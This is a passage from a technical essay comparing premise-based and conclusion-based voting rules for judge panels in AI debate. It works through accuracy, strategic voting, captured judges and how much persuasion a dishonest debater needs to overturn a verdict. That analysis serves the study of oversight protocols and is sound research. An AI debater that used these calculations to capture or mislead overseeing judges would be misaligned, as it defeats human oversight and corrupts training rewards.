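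### More subclaims

If judges accept each of *k* subclaims independently with probability *p*, the share who accept all of them is *p*ᵏ. Suppose every subclaim is true and *p* is 0.8. Then 51% of judges accept all the subclaims when there are three (0.8³ = 0.512), but only 41% do when there are four (0.8⁴ = 0.410). With four or more subclaims, a large panel will almost surely accept every subclaim but reject the root claim.

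The chance that the two rules disagree is the probability that every subclaim passes minus the probability that most judges each accept every subclaim. This gives the following figures for smaller panels.

| True subclaims | Judges who accept all of them | Split, 3 judges | Split, 11 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 10% | 14% |
| 3 | 51% | 20% | 43% |
| 4 | 41% | 28% | 69% |

With three subclaims, the chance of a split falls to zero as the panel grows, because 51% is a majority. But the margin is so thin that a panel of 1,001 judges would still split about 22% of the time.

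List proves the general version for *k* subclaims. When all the subclaims are true and judges are better than chance, splits become certain in large panels if competence is below the *k*-th root of one half, and vanish if it is above. To avoid splits in large panels, judges therefore need to be right about each subclaim more than 71% of the time for two subclaims, 87% for five, 93% for ten and 97% for twenty. A debate about a long argument could easily contain twenty subclaims, and the debaters largely decide how many there are.

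If a subclaim is false and judges are better than chance at spotting this, a large panel votes it down and both rules reject the root claim. So in this model, when the two rules disagree on a large panel, the root claim is nearly always true and the conclusion-based rule is wrong. With small panels, it is harder to tell which rule is right.

### Which rule is right more often

The standard starting point is Condorcet's 18th-century jury theorem. If an odd number of judges vote independently on one claim, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority is more reliable than any one judge, and its reliability approaches certainty as the panel grows. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, apply the theorem to a university department's tenure decision, where the candidate must be good enough at both teaching and research. They assume that each judge is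 equally good at assessing both subclaims, and that being right about one makes a judge no more likely to be right about the other.

Take three judges who are each right about each subclaim with probability 0.7. A majority is right about a given subclaim if all three judges are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The premise-based rule derives the verdict from the majority vote on each of the two subclaims. Under the conclusion-based rule, the panel accepts the final claim if at least two of the three judges accept both subclaims. If each judge does so with probability *r*, the panel accepts the claim with probability 3*r*² − 2*r*³.

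| | Premise-based rule accepts | One judge accepts (*r*) | Conclusion-based rule accepts | Premise-based rule is right | Conclusion-based rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both subclaims true | 0.784² = 0.615 | 0.7² = 0.49 | 0.485 | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| One true, one false | 0.784 × 0.216 = 0.169 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.114 | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Both false | 0.216² = 0.047 | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.023 | 95.3% | 97.7% |

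The conclusion-based rule accepts the root claim less often, so it does better when the claim is false and worse when it is true. If the four possible cases (both true, only A true, only B true, neither true) are equally likely, the middle row counts twice and the rules are practically tied. The premise-based rule is then right 80.7% of the time on average, and the conclusion-based rule 80.9%.

The tie doesn't survive a larger panel.

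| Judges | Premise-based rule is right | Conclusion-based rule is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80.7% | 80.9% |
| 5 | 85.0% | 83.6% |
| 11 | 92.5% | 86.1% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 85.5% |

Adding judges eventually makes the conclusion-based rule worse. Each judge accepts a true root claim with probability 0.49, which is below one half, so a very large panel almost certainly rejects it. The rule is then right only in the three cases where the root claim is false, and its average accuracy falls towards 75%.

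Bovens and Rabinowicz find the same pattern more generally. The premise-based rule is usually more accurate, but the conclusion-based rule tends to be more accurate when the panel is small, the judges are not very competent and the subclaims are seldom true. List shows that all of this reverses when one true subclaim is enough to make the root claim true. The premise-based rule then does better when every subclaim is false, and the conclusion-based rule does better when at least one is true.

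### What a split is evidence of

When a three-judge panel splits, each subclaim passes by two votes to one. A yes and a no from equally competent judges cancel out, leaving one yes for each subclaim. If a subclaim was as likely to be true as false beforehand, one yes from a judge who is right 70% of the time makes it 70% likely to be true. The root claim is then true with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the two rules' verdicts are almost equally likely to be right. They are equally likely when competence is about 71%, the square root of one half.

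Under these assumptions, each vote is evidence only about its own subclaim. Once the totals for A and B are known, it doesn't matter whether the same judges voted for both. This supports Pettit's view that a group should ignore the overlap between its majorities, but only if the judges' errors are independent.

The same method applies when every judge rejects the root claim because each doubts a different subclaim. With three judges and three subclaims, each subclaim again has one more yes vote than no votes. The root claim is true with probability 0.7³ = 0.34, so the premise-based rule is probably wrong to accept it. But with nine judges and nine subclaims, each subclaim has eight yes votes and one no vote, a margin of seven. Each is then 99.7% likely to be true, and the root claim is about 98% likely to be true, so the premise-based rule is probably right to accept it.

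So the size of the majorities on the subclaims matters more than how many judges accept the root claim. The ordinary premise-based rule treats a vote of two to one the same as a vote of eight to one. *Voting procedures for complex collective decisions* considers a "sophisticated" premise-based rule that takes the size of the majorities into account.

### Right for the right reasons

A panel can also reject a false root claim by luck. Suppose the code works but has a security hole, and the panel decides that it is secure but doesn't work. The panel is right to reject the code, but wrong about both subclaims.

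Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore calculate separately how often each rule is right for the right reasons. The premise-based rule meets this standard when the majority is right about each subclaim, and the conclusion-based rule meets it when more than half the judges are each right about every subclaim. Whenever more than half the judges are right about every subclaim, the majority is also right about each one, so the premise-based rule never does worse on this measure. In the three-judge example, the premise-based rule is right for the right reasons 61.5% of the time and the conclusion-based rule 48.5%, whichever subclaims are true. About 19 points of the premise-based rule's average accuracy come from luck, compared with 32 points for the conclusion-based rule.

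Hartmann and Sprenger (2012), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, object that this comparison was unfair to the conclusion-based side. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in their full paper, *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006), count that side as wrong whenever no single judgment set has the support of more than half the panel. Hartmann and Sprenger propose a stronger rival, which adopts the complete judgment set with the most supporters and breaks ties by a fixed convention. They still find that the premise-based rule is the best, among all rules that meet some modest conditions, at getting every proposition right. Their proof doesn't assume that the subclaims are equally likely or independent of each other, but it does assume that the judges are equally competent and make independent errors.

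How much the reasons matter depends on what the verdict is for. Hartmann and Sprenger give the example of an employer who turns down a job applicant on mistaken grounds. The applicant can contest the decision, even if the employer had other good reasons for it. If a debate only decides whether to merge one piece of code, rejecting bad code for the wrong reason does no harm. But if the verdict also decides which AI system to reward in training, the reason matters more. A panel may reject insecure code because the critic wrongly convinced it that the code doesn't work, and training then rewards the critic for a false objection.

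### When one kind of mistake is worse

Merging unsafe code is often worse than holding back safe code, so a designer may not want the rule with the best average accuracy. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, compare the rules using receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, which plots how often a rule accepts true claims against how often it accepts false ones. For false claims, they use the hardest case, in which only one of the two subclaims is false.

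For 11 judges with competence 0.7, the premise-based rule accepts 85.0% of true root claims and 7.2% of false ones with one true and one false subclaim. The conclusion-based rule accepts 47.3% of the same true claims and 1.5% of the same false ones. Alabert and Farré compare the rules by a weighted sum of their error rates, with weight *w* on false acceptances and 1 − *w* on false rejections, and prefer the rule with the smaller sum. They prove that, with equal weights, this is the premise-based rule for every odd panel of three or more judges and every competence above one half.

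This differs from the near tie in the three-judge example because the cases are weighted differently. Alabert and Farré give equal weight to one case in which the root claim is true and one in which it is false, whereas the average over four equally likely cases includes three in which the root claim is false.

With three judges, the conclusion-based rule is better exactly when *w* exceeds the judges' competence. This follows from how often split profiles occur, since the rules differ only on those. At competence 0.7, a split occurs 13.0% of the time if both subclaims are true and 5.6% of the time if one is false, a ratio of 7 to 3. The conclusion-based rule is therefore better only if a false acceptance is more than 7/3 times as bad as a false rejection. This threshold is usually much higher in larger panels. With 11 judges, it is about 2.6 at competence 0.6, 11 at 0.75 and 64 at 0.9.

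These weights must reflect both how common each case is and how bad each mistake is. If code with one fault is five times as common as sound code, a designer who considers both mistakes equally bad should use a weight of five to one. That weight would favour the conclusion-based rule for three judges at competence 0.75, but not for eleven.

Alabert and Farré also test a compromise rule, which accepts the root claim if the judges who accept both subclaims, A and B, outnumber those who reject A and also outnumber those who reject B. On panels of three or five, it always agrees with the conclusion-based rule. With 11 judges at competence 0.7, it accepts 60.5% of true root claims and 2.1% of false ones, and it beats both usual rules for some weights.

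### Assumptions that a debate breaks

These results assume that judges are equally good at assessing every subclaim. In a debate, some subclaims will be much harder than others, and judges may do worse than chance on a false one that sounds right. Suppose a root claim has two true subclaims, which judges assess correctly 80% of the time, and a false one that only 40% of judges notice is false. Three judges then accept the false root claim 52% of the time under the premise-based rule and 33% under the conclusion-based rule. With 11 judges, the figures are 74% and 21%. The premise-based rule gets worse because a larger panel is more likely to have a majority that accepts the false subclaim. The conclusion-based rule improves because each judge has only a 38% chance of accepting all three subclaims, so a majority is less likely to do so as the panel grows.

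Judges also differ in how careful they are. If half of all potential judges are right 90% of the time and the other half guess, average competence is still 70%, but errors cluster, because a judge who is wrong about A is more likely to be a guesser and so to be wrong about B. When both subclaims are true, 53% of judges now accept both, instead of 49%. Since that is more than half, the conclusion-based rule now reaches the right conclusion in very large panels.

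Clustering also makes a split on a three-judge panel stronger evidence that a subclaim is false. If both subclaims are true, a split requires one judge who is right about both and two who each make one mistake, whereas if one subclaim is false, it requires one judge who is right about both, one who makes one mistake and one who is wrong about both. When errors cluster, judges are more often wrong about both subclaims, so the chance that the root claim is true, given a split, falls from 49% to 36%. The overlap between majorities is therefore evidence after all, and it favours the conclusion-based verdict. List notes that in the extreme case, where a judge who is right about one subclaim is always right about the other, the two rules never disagree.

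Finally, the judges' errors are unlikely to be independent. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that a majority can still be more reliable than a single judge when everyone listens to the same opinion leaders, provided that the leaders' influence is not overwhelming. But in a debate the whole panel hears the same two debaters, whose training rewards persuasion, and AI judges built on the same model may also tend to miss the same errors.

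Suppose A is true and B is false, and the proponent has a 30% chance of fooling all three judges about B and otherwise fools none of them. Each judge is still right about B 70% of the time, but the judges always agree about it. They can disagree only about A, so the two rules always give the same verdict. The panel accepts the false root claim 23.5% of the time under either rule. When errors were independent, it did so 16.9% of the time under the premise-based rule and 11.4% under the conclusion-based rule.

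## Which rule gives a dishonest judge more power?

The calculations so far assume that judges vote for what they believe. Debaters have no vote, so a debater who would lose an honest count has to influence the judges. The debater can win over a judge entirely, and this captured judge then votes however the debater needs. The debater can also lead a judge to care more about the outcome than about the subclaims. For example, a critic who dwells on the damage from a security breach may not change a judge's mind about whether the code works, but may make that judge willing to vote against any claim that would let the code through.

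### Voting against a subclaim one believes

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, asked which voting rules leave room for insincere votes. Their example, taken from Bovens and Rabinowicz, is a three-member committee deciding on tenure. Member 1 thinks the candidate is good at both teaching and research, member 2 only at teaching, and member 3 only at research. The votes follow the same pattern as the code panel's, and the premise-based rule grants tenure because each subclaim passes two to one.

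Member 3 opposes tenure but believes the candidate is a good researcher. If member 3 votes no on research anyway, research fails by two votes to one and the candidate doesn't get tenure. Member 2 could do the same by voting no on teaching. Under the conclusion-based rule, neither has any reason to lie, because members vote only on tenure and an honest no helps to defeat it.

With three judges and two subclaims that must both hold, a judge can change the root verdict in this way exactly when the honest votes form a split profile.

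Dietrich and List separate the opportunity to manipulate from the incentive. The opportunity depends only on the voting rule. A rule is manipulable if a judge can vote insincerely to change the panel's verdict on some proposition to match their own view. The incentive depends on what the judge wants, and a judge may believe a claim without wanting the panel to accept it. Their example is an oil company owner who believes carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming but will pay higher taxes if the panel agrees.

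Member 3's lie also leads the committee to conclude that the candidate is a poor researcher, which member 3 thinks is false. An "outcome-oriented" judge, who cares only about the verdict on the root claim, would still tell the lie, but a "reason-oriented" judge, who cares only about the panel's verdicts on the subclaims, would not.

### Which rules are safe from insincere votes?

Dietrich and List prove that a voting rule that works for every combination of rational ballots is non-manipulable if and only if it is independent and monotonic. Independence means that the panel's answer on a claim depends only on the votes on that claim. Monotonicity means that extra support for a claim never makes the panel reject it.

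One direction of the proof starts with a rule that has both properties and a judge who disagrees with the panel's verdict on a claim φ. If the judge changes only votes on other claims, the verdict on φ stays the same by independence. If the judge changes the vote on φ, this adds support for the verdict the judge dislikes, so that verdict stays the same by monotonicity.

For the other direction, suppose the rule is not independent. Then some judge can change the verdict on φ by switching between two ballots that give the same answer on φ. The panel agrees with that answer after one ballot and disagrees after the other. If the judge's honest ballot is the one that leads to disagreement, the judge gains by submitting the other ballot. If the rule is not monotonic, a judge who opposes φ can sometimes defeat it by voting for it.

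The theorem also holds for any part of the agenda taken separately. The conclusion-based rule is independent and monotonic on the whole agenda, since it counts votes on the root claim and accepts no other claim, so it is non-manipulable. The premise-based rule has both properties on the subclaims, where it is ordinary majority voting, but its root verdict depends on votes about other claims. A judge can therefore manipulate the root verdict but none of the subclaim verdicts. This makes the premise-based rule strategy-proof for reason-oriented judges, who can never get a result they prefer by voting insincerely, but not for outcome-oriented judges.

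The conclusion-based rule's advantage comes from leaving the subclaims undecided. A second theorem shows that if the panel has to answer every question on a path-connected agenda, dictatorships are the only non-manipulable rules that satisfy universal domain, collective rationality and responsiveness. Responsiveness is a mild condition requiring that the panel accept each proposition for some combinations of votes and reject it for others, unless the proposition is always true or always false. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved the counterpart for elections in the 1970s. They showed that if an election has three or more possible winners, dictatorships are the only methods under which no voter can ever gain by voting insincerely.

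The theorem doesn't apply if the designers fix the connection rule in advance, since the panel can then require unanimity to accept each claim without contradicting itself. That procedure is both monotonic and independent. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) prove a theorem that also covers a fixed connection rule. It applies whenever three or more answers are jointly inconsistent but become consistent once any one is removed, as with yes to A, yes to B and no to the root claim. For such agendas, every rule that satisfies universal domain and collective rationality is manipulable if it treats judges alike and is neutral between any two judgment sets that divide the panel. The unanimity procedure isn't neutral in this sense, because when some judges accept every claim and the rest reject every claim, it always adopts the judgments of those who reject,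 even if there is only one of them.

Non-manipulability is also the wrong test for a captured judge. A debater who captures a dictator wins every debate, and under the unanimity procedure, a critic can win by capturing any one judge. Even the conclusion-based rule is strategy-proof only for judges who want the panel to share their opinions. The oil company's owner would vote against their belief under any rule that gives their vote any weight.

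*Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations* (Dokow and Falik, 2018) compares three definitions of manipulation. In a partial manipulation, the judge gains the panel's agreement on at least one claim. In a Hamming manipulation, the judge gains agreement on more claims than they lose it on. In a full manipulation, the judge gains agreement on at least one claim without losing it on any other. Dokow and Falik show that every agenda allows some rule that treats judges alike and is immune to full manipulation.

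Member 3's lie is only a partial manipulation, because it gains agreement on tenure and loses it on research. The same is true in any debate with a single root claim under the premise-based rule. An honest vote already does all a judge can to secure agreement on each subclaim, so a lie that changes the root verdict must lose agreement on at least one subclaim. A judge who gives every claim equal weight therefore never gains by lying. A judge who gives the root claim more weight can gain, and a debater can try to persuade judges to weigh it that way.

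### When every judge cares only about the outcome

Suppose the judges on the code panel care only about whether the code goes in. Judges 2 and 3 think it should not, so they vote no on both subclaims.

| | A, honest vote | B, honest vote | A, strategic vote | B, strategic vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no | no |
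| Majority | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | no, 1–2 | no, 1–2 |

The premise-based rule now rejects the root claim, as the conclusion-based rule does. Dietrich and List prove that when judges vote this way, the two rules agree for any combination of opinions and any number of judges and subclaims. If the root claim requires every subclaim, judges who accept it vote yes on all of them and judges who reject it vote no on all of them. Each subclaim then gets exactly as many yes votes as the root claim would get in a direct vote. The same ballots also produce the conclusion-based verdict if one true subclaim is enough to establish the root claim.

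These ballots are weakly dominant strategies, meaning no other ballot serves the judge better, whatever the rest of the panel does. The judge therefore doesn't need to know the others' judgments to choose one. In general, though, Dietrich and List note in their later paper that whether judges exploit an opportunity to manipulate depends partly on such knowledge.

When every subclaim must hold, only the critic benefits from outcome-oriented judges, because a judge who accepts the root claim already votes yes on every subclaim and has nothing to gain by misreporting. On the code panel, if either judge 2 or judge 3 votes strategically, the proponent loses the advantage that the premise-based rule gave them. If all the judges vote strategically, the panel also loses the extra accuracy that comes from voting on subclaims. For 11 judges who are right about each of two subclaims 70% of the time,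 average accuracy falls from 92.5% to 86.1%, the conclusion-based figure calculated earlier.

The two rules then agree on the root claim, but the premise-based rule leaves a misleading record. By voting strategically, the code panel finds that the code doesn't work and that it isn't secure, although a majority believes it works and a majority believes it is secure. If the designers reward AI systems according to the subclaim verdicts, they will reward the critic for two objections that most of the panel thought were wrong.

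Recursive debate has the same weakness, because an outcome-oriented judge who opposes the merge votes no on whichever subclaim the critic disputes. In effect the panel is voting on the root claim, and the critic no longer needs to find the weakest subclaim. Judges can do this only if they know the root claim and how the disputed subclaim bears on it, which they could work out by reading the earlier rounds.

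### One captured judge on a panel of three

Suppose a panel of three judges votes on two subclaims, A and B, which must both hold for the root claim to hold. One judge is captured. The other two vote at random, each equally likely to accept both subclaims, only A, only B, or neither, so their ballots can combine in 4 × 4 = 16 equally likely ways. The captured judge decides the root verdict when changing their ballot can change whether the panel accepts the root claim.

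| What the other two judges accept | Combinations | Captured judge decides, premise-based | Captured judge decides, conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept A and B | 1 | no | no |
| One accepts A and B, the other only A | 2 | yes | yes |
| One accepts A and B, the other only B | 2 | yes | yes |
| One accepts A and B, the other neither | 2 | yes | yes |
| One accepts only A, the other only B | 2 | yes | no |
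| Any other pair | 7 | no | no |
| Total in which the captured judge decides | | 8 of 16 (50%) | 6 of 16 (37.5%) |

The difference comes entirely from the fifth row, where both of the other judges reject the root claim, but for different reasons. If the captured judge accepts both subclaims, the result is a split profile, and the premise-based rule accepts a root claim that neither of the other judges believes.

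Only a proponent can use this extra power. If a proponent's captured judge votes yes on everything, the panel accepts the root claim in 9 of the 16 possible combinations of the other two judges' subclaim votes under the premise-based rule, and in 7 under the conclusion-based rule. If a critic's captured judge votes no on everything, the panel accepts the root claim in only 1 of the 16 under either rule, because both other judges must accept both subclaims.

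Random voting is a crude assumption, but on a panel of three the comparison doesn't depend on it. Under the conclusion-based rule, a captured judge decides the root verdict only if one of the other judges accepts every subclaim and the other rejects at least one. In that case, the other two judges split on each subclaim that one of them rejects and both accept the rest, so the captured judge also decides the verdict under the premise-based rule. The premise-based rule therefore gives a captured judge at least as much power on such a panel, however the others vote and however many subclaims there are.

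On larger panels, the answer can depend on whether the root claim is true. The next table shows how often the captured judge decides the verdict when the other judges are honest, assess each subclaim correctly 70% of the time and make independent errors.

| Judges, including the captured one | True root claim: premise-based | True root claim: conclusion-based | One false subclaim: premise-based | One false subclaim: conclusion-based |
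|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59% | 50% | 42% | 33% |
| 5 | 41% | 37% | 26% | 17% |
| 11 | 19% | 25% | 10% | 3% |

With 11 judges, a captured judge has about three times as much power over a false root claim under the premise-based rule as under the conclusion-based rule, because an honest judge accepts both subclaims only 21% of the time and a direct vote on the root claim is therefore rarely close. When the root claim is true, an honest judge accepts both subclaims 49% of the time, so a direct vote is often nearly tied, while each subclaim usually passes comfortably. On a panel of this size, the premise-based rule is therefore more vulnerable to a dishonest proponent, and the conclusion-based rule to a dishonest critic attacking a true claim.

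### Is manipulation too hard to compute?

A rule that can be manipulated in theory might still be safe in practice if judges cannot work out which lie to tell. In *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012) studied this for the premise-based rule, assuming that a judge knows everyone's ballots and wants the panel's judgments to match their own on as many propositions as possible. Deciding whether such a judge can gain by lying is NP-complete. This means a proposed lie is easy to check, but no known method can quickly determine whether a useful lie exists in every large case.

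In their proof, Endriss and colleagues build a well-known hard problem into the conclusion. The problem is to decide whether some combination of true and false values for the variables in a complicated logical formula makes the formula true. They construct a panel of three that votes on each variable and on two further subclaims, *q*₁ and *q*₂. The conclusion is true if *q*₁ is true, or if *q*₂ and the formula are both true.

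The third judge accepts *q*₁ and therefore the conclusion, but the other two reject *q*₁. Those two disagree about everything else, so the third judge decides the panel's answers on *q*₂ and all the variables. The third judge can get the conclusion accepted only by finding values that make the formula true, which is the hard problem. The agenda lists the conclusion many times in equivalent forms, so that getting it accepted outweighs the subclaims the judge may have to give up by lying.

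A debate has no such formula to protect it. If every subclaim must hold, a judge who wants the root claim to fail can vote no on all of them without any calculation. If the connection rule is more complicated, a computer can quickly check every possible ballot, since two subclaims allow 4 and twenty allow about a million. Endriss and colleagues themselves warn against relying on this kind of computational hardness for protection in practice.

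Bredereck and Luo (2024), in *Complexity of Manipulation and Bribery in Premise-Based Judgment Aggregation with Simple Formulas*, studied short conclusions that are true if at least one of a list of subclaims is. Their results also apply to conclusions that require every subclaim on the list. Several versions of the manipulation problem become easy for such conclusions, including deciding whether one judge could change the outcome at all. The version that counts agreements stays hard even for lists of three subclaims without negations, but becomes easy for lists of two. That hardness result again requires an agenda with many overlapping conclusions, whereas a debate has one root claim.

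Problems that are hard in the worst case may still be solvable in practice. *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Manipulation and Bribery in Judgment Aggregation* shows that manipulation under various voting rules belongs to a class of problems that most computer scientists believe is even harder, but it also presents effective algorithms for manipulation. Bribery, in which an outsider changes judges' votes, belongs to the same class.

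### Strategic judges who want the right answer

A judge may also vote insincerely to help the panel reach the truth. *Premise-based versus outcome-based information aggregation* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2015) models judges who all want the correct root verdict but have only private, unreliable evidence about the subclaims. A judge's vote changes the result only when the other votes are evenly balanced, and that balance is itself evidence. A judge who takes this into account may have good reason to vote against their own evidence. Judges may also do so because they consider one kind of mistake worse than the other.

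In an equilibrium of this model, no judge could improve the panel's expected result by voting differently. De Clippel and Eliaz prove that the premise-based rule can reproduce any equilibrium of the conclusion-based rule in which all judges follow the same strategy. The judges agree that one combination of subclaim votes means yes and another means no, much as Dietrich and List's outcome-oriented judges do. The premise-based rule can therefore do at least as well as the conclusion-based rule, for any connection rule and any reliability of evidence.

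It can also do better. In one of their examples, three judges consider three subclaims, and the root claim is true if at least two of them are. There is a 40% chance that only the first and third subclaims are true, a 15% chance that only the first is, and a 15% chance that only the third is. The judges see the facts correctly unless the first and third subclaims are both true. In that case, each judge sees both as true with probability 1/2, only the first with probability 1/4, and only the third with probability 1/4.

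If the judges vote honestly on the subclaims, the panel errs only when at least two judges miss the same true subclaim, so its error rate is 12.5%. Honest votes on the root claim give an error rate of 20%. A panel voting on the root claim can reduce this to 17.2% if judges who see only the first or only the third subclaim as true vote yes one time in five, which is the lowest rate possible when all the judges use the same strategy. If one judge sees only the first subclaim as true and another sees only the third, their votes on the subclaims can together show that both are true, but a direct vote on the root claim loses that information.

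The advantage almost always disappears on very large panels, because strategic judges can correct the conclusion-based rule's bias towards rejection. If judges are right about each of two subclaims 70% of the time and vote honestly on the root claim, a large panel wrongly rejects a true root claim, as before. If judges who doubt either subclaim instead vote yes a quarter of the time, the expected share of yes votes is 62% when both subclaims are true, 41% when one is, and 32% when neither is, so a large panel almost always gets the right answer.

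But these results hold only if the judges know roughly how reliable they all are and vote yes against their own evidence at a suitable rate. Every judge in the model also wants the correct verdict, so the results don't apply to a panel with a captured judge.

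## Which rule takes a debater less persuasion to overturn?

Most debaters will never control a judge, so a losing debater has to change judges' minds, usually about one point at a time. This section assumes that judges always vote for what they believe and that the debater can change individual votes, each of which is one judge's opinion on one subclaim. The safer rule is the one under which the debater must change more votes, or votes that are harder to change, to get a false verdict.

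Researchers in judgment aggregation study a similar problem, which they call bribery. *Bribery and Control in Judgment Aggregation*, by Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues, defines bribery as an outsider rewriting the whole ballots of up to *k* judges. In microbribery, the outsider changes up to *k* individual votes on premises, and each judge's view of the conclusion updates automatically. Microbribery describes a debater better, because a judge may still think the code works after the critic convinces them that it is insecure.

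The bribery papers study how hard it is to find the right votes to change, not how many changes each voting rule requires. They also mostly leave out the conclusion-based rule. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) calls that rule "unexplored" because it leaves the subclaims undecided, which may be good enough for law but not for judgment aggregation in general. The counts below are therefore new calculations from the definitions of the two rules, and they describe idealised panels, not real ones.

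### Each debater has a cheaper rule

When the root claim requires every subclaim to hold, the premise-based rule accepts every root claim that the conclusion-based rule accepts, because each judge who accepts all the subclaims also supports each one. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010) make the same point in *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues* about a jury that decides guilt on two issues.

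A critic therefore never needs more persuasion to win under the conclusion-based rule than under the premise-based rule, because any vote changes that make the premise-based rule reject the root claim also make the conclusion-based rule reject it. A proponent never needs more under the premise-based rule, because any vote changes that make the conclusion-based rule accept the root claim also make the premise-based rule accept it. Both results hold whatever the judges believed at the start and however much persuasion each change takes.

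Let cᵢⱼ be the amount of persuasion needed to get judge *i* to vote no on subclaim *j*, and dᵢⱼ the amount needed to get a yes. Either amount is zero if the judge already votes that way. S is any group of judges just large enough to be a majority.

| | Premise-based rule | Conclusion-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Choose one subclaim *j* and a majority S, and pay cᵢⱼ for each judge in S | Choose a majority S, and for each judge in S pay the lowest cᵢⱼ on any subclaim |
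| Proponent | For each subclaim *j*, choose the cheapest majority S and pay dᵢⱼ for each judge in it | Choose one majority S, and pay dᵢⱼ for each judge in it on every subclaim |

Under the premise-based rule, the critic has to persuade a majority of judges to accept the same objection, while the proponent can win each subclaim with a different majority. Under the conclusion-based rule, the critic can persuade each judge with a different objection, while the proponent has to convince the same majority of every subclaim.

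### Three judges and two subclaims

Three judges who vote on two subclaims, A and B, cast six votes. If all six are yes, defeating the root claim takes at least two changed votes, and there are 15 possible pairs. Under the premise-based rule, both changes must fall on the same subclaim, so 6 pairs work, three for A and three for B. Under the conclusion-based rule, the changes must fall on different judges, which excludes only three pairs, one per judge, so 12 work.

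If all six votes are no, the proponent has to change four under either rule. Under the premise-based rule, these can be the votes of any two judges on A and any two on B, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 possible sets. Under the conclusion-based rule, they must be both votes of any two judges, which gives only three possible sets.

| Starting votes | Changes needed under either rule | Possible sets | Sets that work, premise-based | Sets that work, conclusion-based |
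|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges accept both subclaims | 2, by the critic | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| All judges reject both subclaims | 4, by the proponent | 15 | 9 | 3 |

The number of sets of votes that would overturn the result if changed matters most to a debater who cannot tell which judges can be persuaded. A critic who changes two votes at random wins 40% of the time under the premise-based rule and 80% under the conclusion-based rule. A proponent who changes four votes at random wins 60% and 20% of the time, respectively.

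These gaps grow quickly as the panel gets larger. If a panel of 11 unanimously accepts both subclaims, a critic needs six changes to overturn the result. About 1.2% of the possible sets of six changes do so under the premise-based rule, compared with 39.6% under the conclusion-based rule. If the panel unanimously rejects both subclaims, the proponent needs 12 changes, and 33.0% of the possible sets overturn the result under the premise-based rule, compared with only 0.07% under the conclusion-based rule.

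The critic has an advantage under both rules. With *n* judges, *n* odd, let *m* = (*n* + 1)/2 be a bare majority. If the judges start by unanimously accepting every subclaim, the critic needs to change *m* individual verdicts, however many subclaims there are. If they start by unanimously rejecting all *k* subclaims, the proponent needs to change *k* × *m*. With ten subclaims and three judges, the critic needs two changes and the proponent needs twenty.

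Real panels will seldom start out unanimous. For most of the 64 possible combinations of votes, a debater has to change the same number of votes under either rule. The number differs for the critic only in the six split profiles, where the conclusion-based rule already rejects the root claim and the premise-based rule would reject it if one vote changed. It differs for the proponent in 12 cases, which are the six split profiles and six others in which two judges accept the same single subclaim and the third accepts only the other one. For example, if two judges accept only A and the third accepts only B, the proponent needs one more vote for B under the premise-based rule but has to win over two judges under the conclusion-based rule.

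### When some votes are easier to change

Judges hold some opinions more firmly than others. Suppose three judges accept all three subclaims of a root claim, but each has doubts about a different one. Changing a judge's vote on the subclaim they have doubts about takes one unit of persuasion, and changing any other vote takes three.

Under the premise-based rule, the critic has to defeat one subclaim, which only one judge doubts. Persuading that judge takes 1 unit of persuasion and persuading another takes 3, for a total of 4. Under the conclusion-based rule, the critic works on two judges' separate doubts, which takes 1 + 1 = 2 units. With nine judges who each doubt a different one of nine subclaims, the totals are 13 units under the premise-based rule and 5 under the conclusion-based rule.

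The two rules differ here because the judges doubt different subclaims. If all three judges doubt the same subclaim, the critic needs 2 units of persuasion under either rule. A premise-based vote therefore protects a true claim best when the judges' doubts have little overlap, as they might on a panel whose members come from different fields.

Scattered doubts also help the proponent once they have become no votes. If each of the three judges already rejects a different subclaim, the premise-based rule still accepts the root claim, so the proponent doesn't need to change any votes. Under the conclusion-based rule, the proponent has to persuade two judges to change one vote each.

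The premise-based rule also lets a proponent win without persuading any expert on their own subject. Suppose that all three judges reject all three subclaims, and that each is an expert on a different one. Changing an expert's vote on that subclaim takes 3 units of persuasion, and changing any other vote takes 1. Under the premise-based rule, the proponent can win each subclaim by persuading the two non-experts, which takes 2 units per subclaim, or 6 altogether. Under the conclusion-based rule, the proponent has to persuade two judges of all three subclaims, which takes 5 units per judge, or 10 altogether.

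Under the premise-based rule, winning over one judge on both subclaims can be enough, as with a captured judge on a panel of three. Suppose two of five judges accept only A, two accept only B, and the fifth accepts neither. If the proponent wins over the fifth judge, both subclaims pass three to two. Under the conclusion-based rule, the proponent would have to win over three judges.

### Other connection rules

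The comparison reverses when one true subclaim is enough to establish the root claim, as in Pettit's story about the time clock. A judge who rejects the root claim then rejects both subclaims, so the premise-based rule rejects every root claim that the conclusion-based rule rejects.

The counts for the proponent and the critic therefore swap. When all three judges reject both subclaims, the proponent needs two changes, and 6 of the 15 possible pairs of changes succeed under the premise-based rule, compared with 12 under the conclusion-based rule. When all three accept both, the critic needs four changes, and 9 of the possible sets succeed under the premise-based rule, compared with 3 under the conclusion-based rule, so the premise-based rule is now easier for the critic to overturn.

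For other connection rules, neither debater has a voting rule that always takes less persuasion to overturn. One example is a root claim that is true if and only if at least two of its three subclaims are true.

| | A | B | C | Root claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | no, 1–2 | no, 1–2 |

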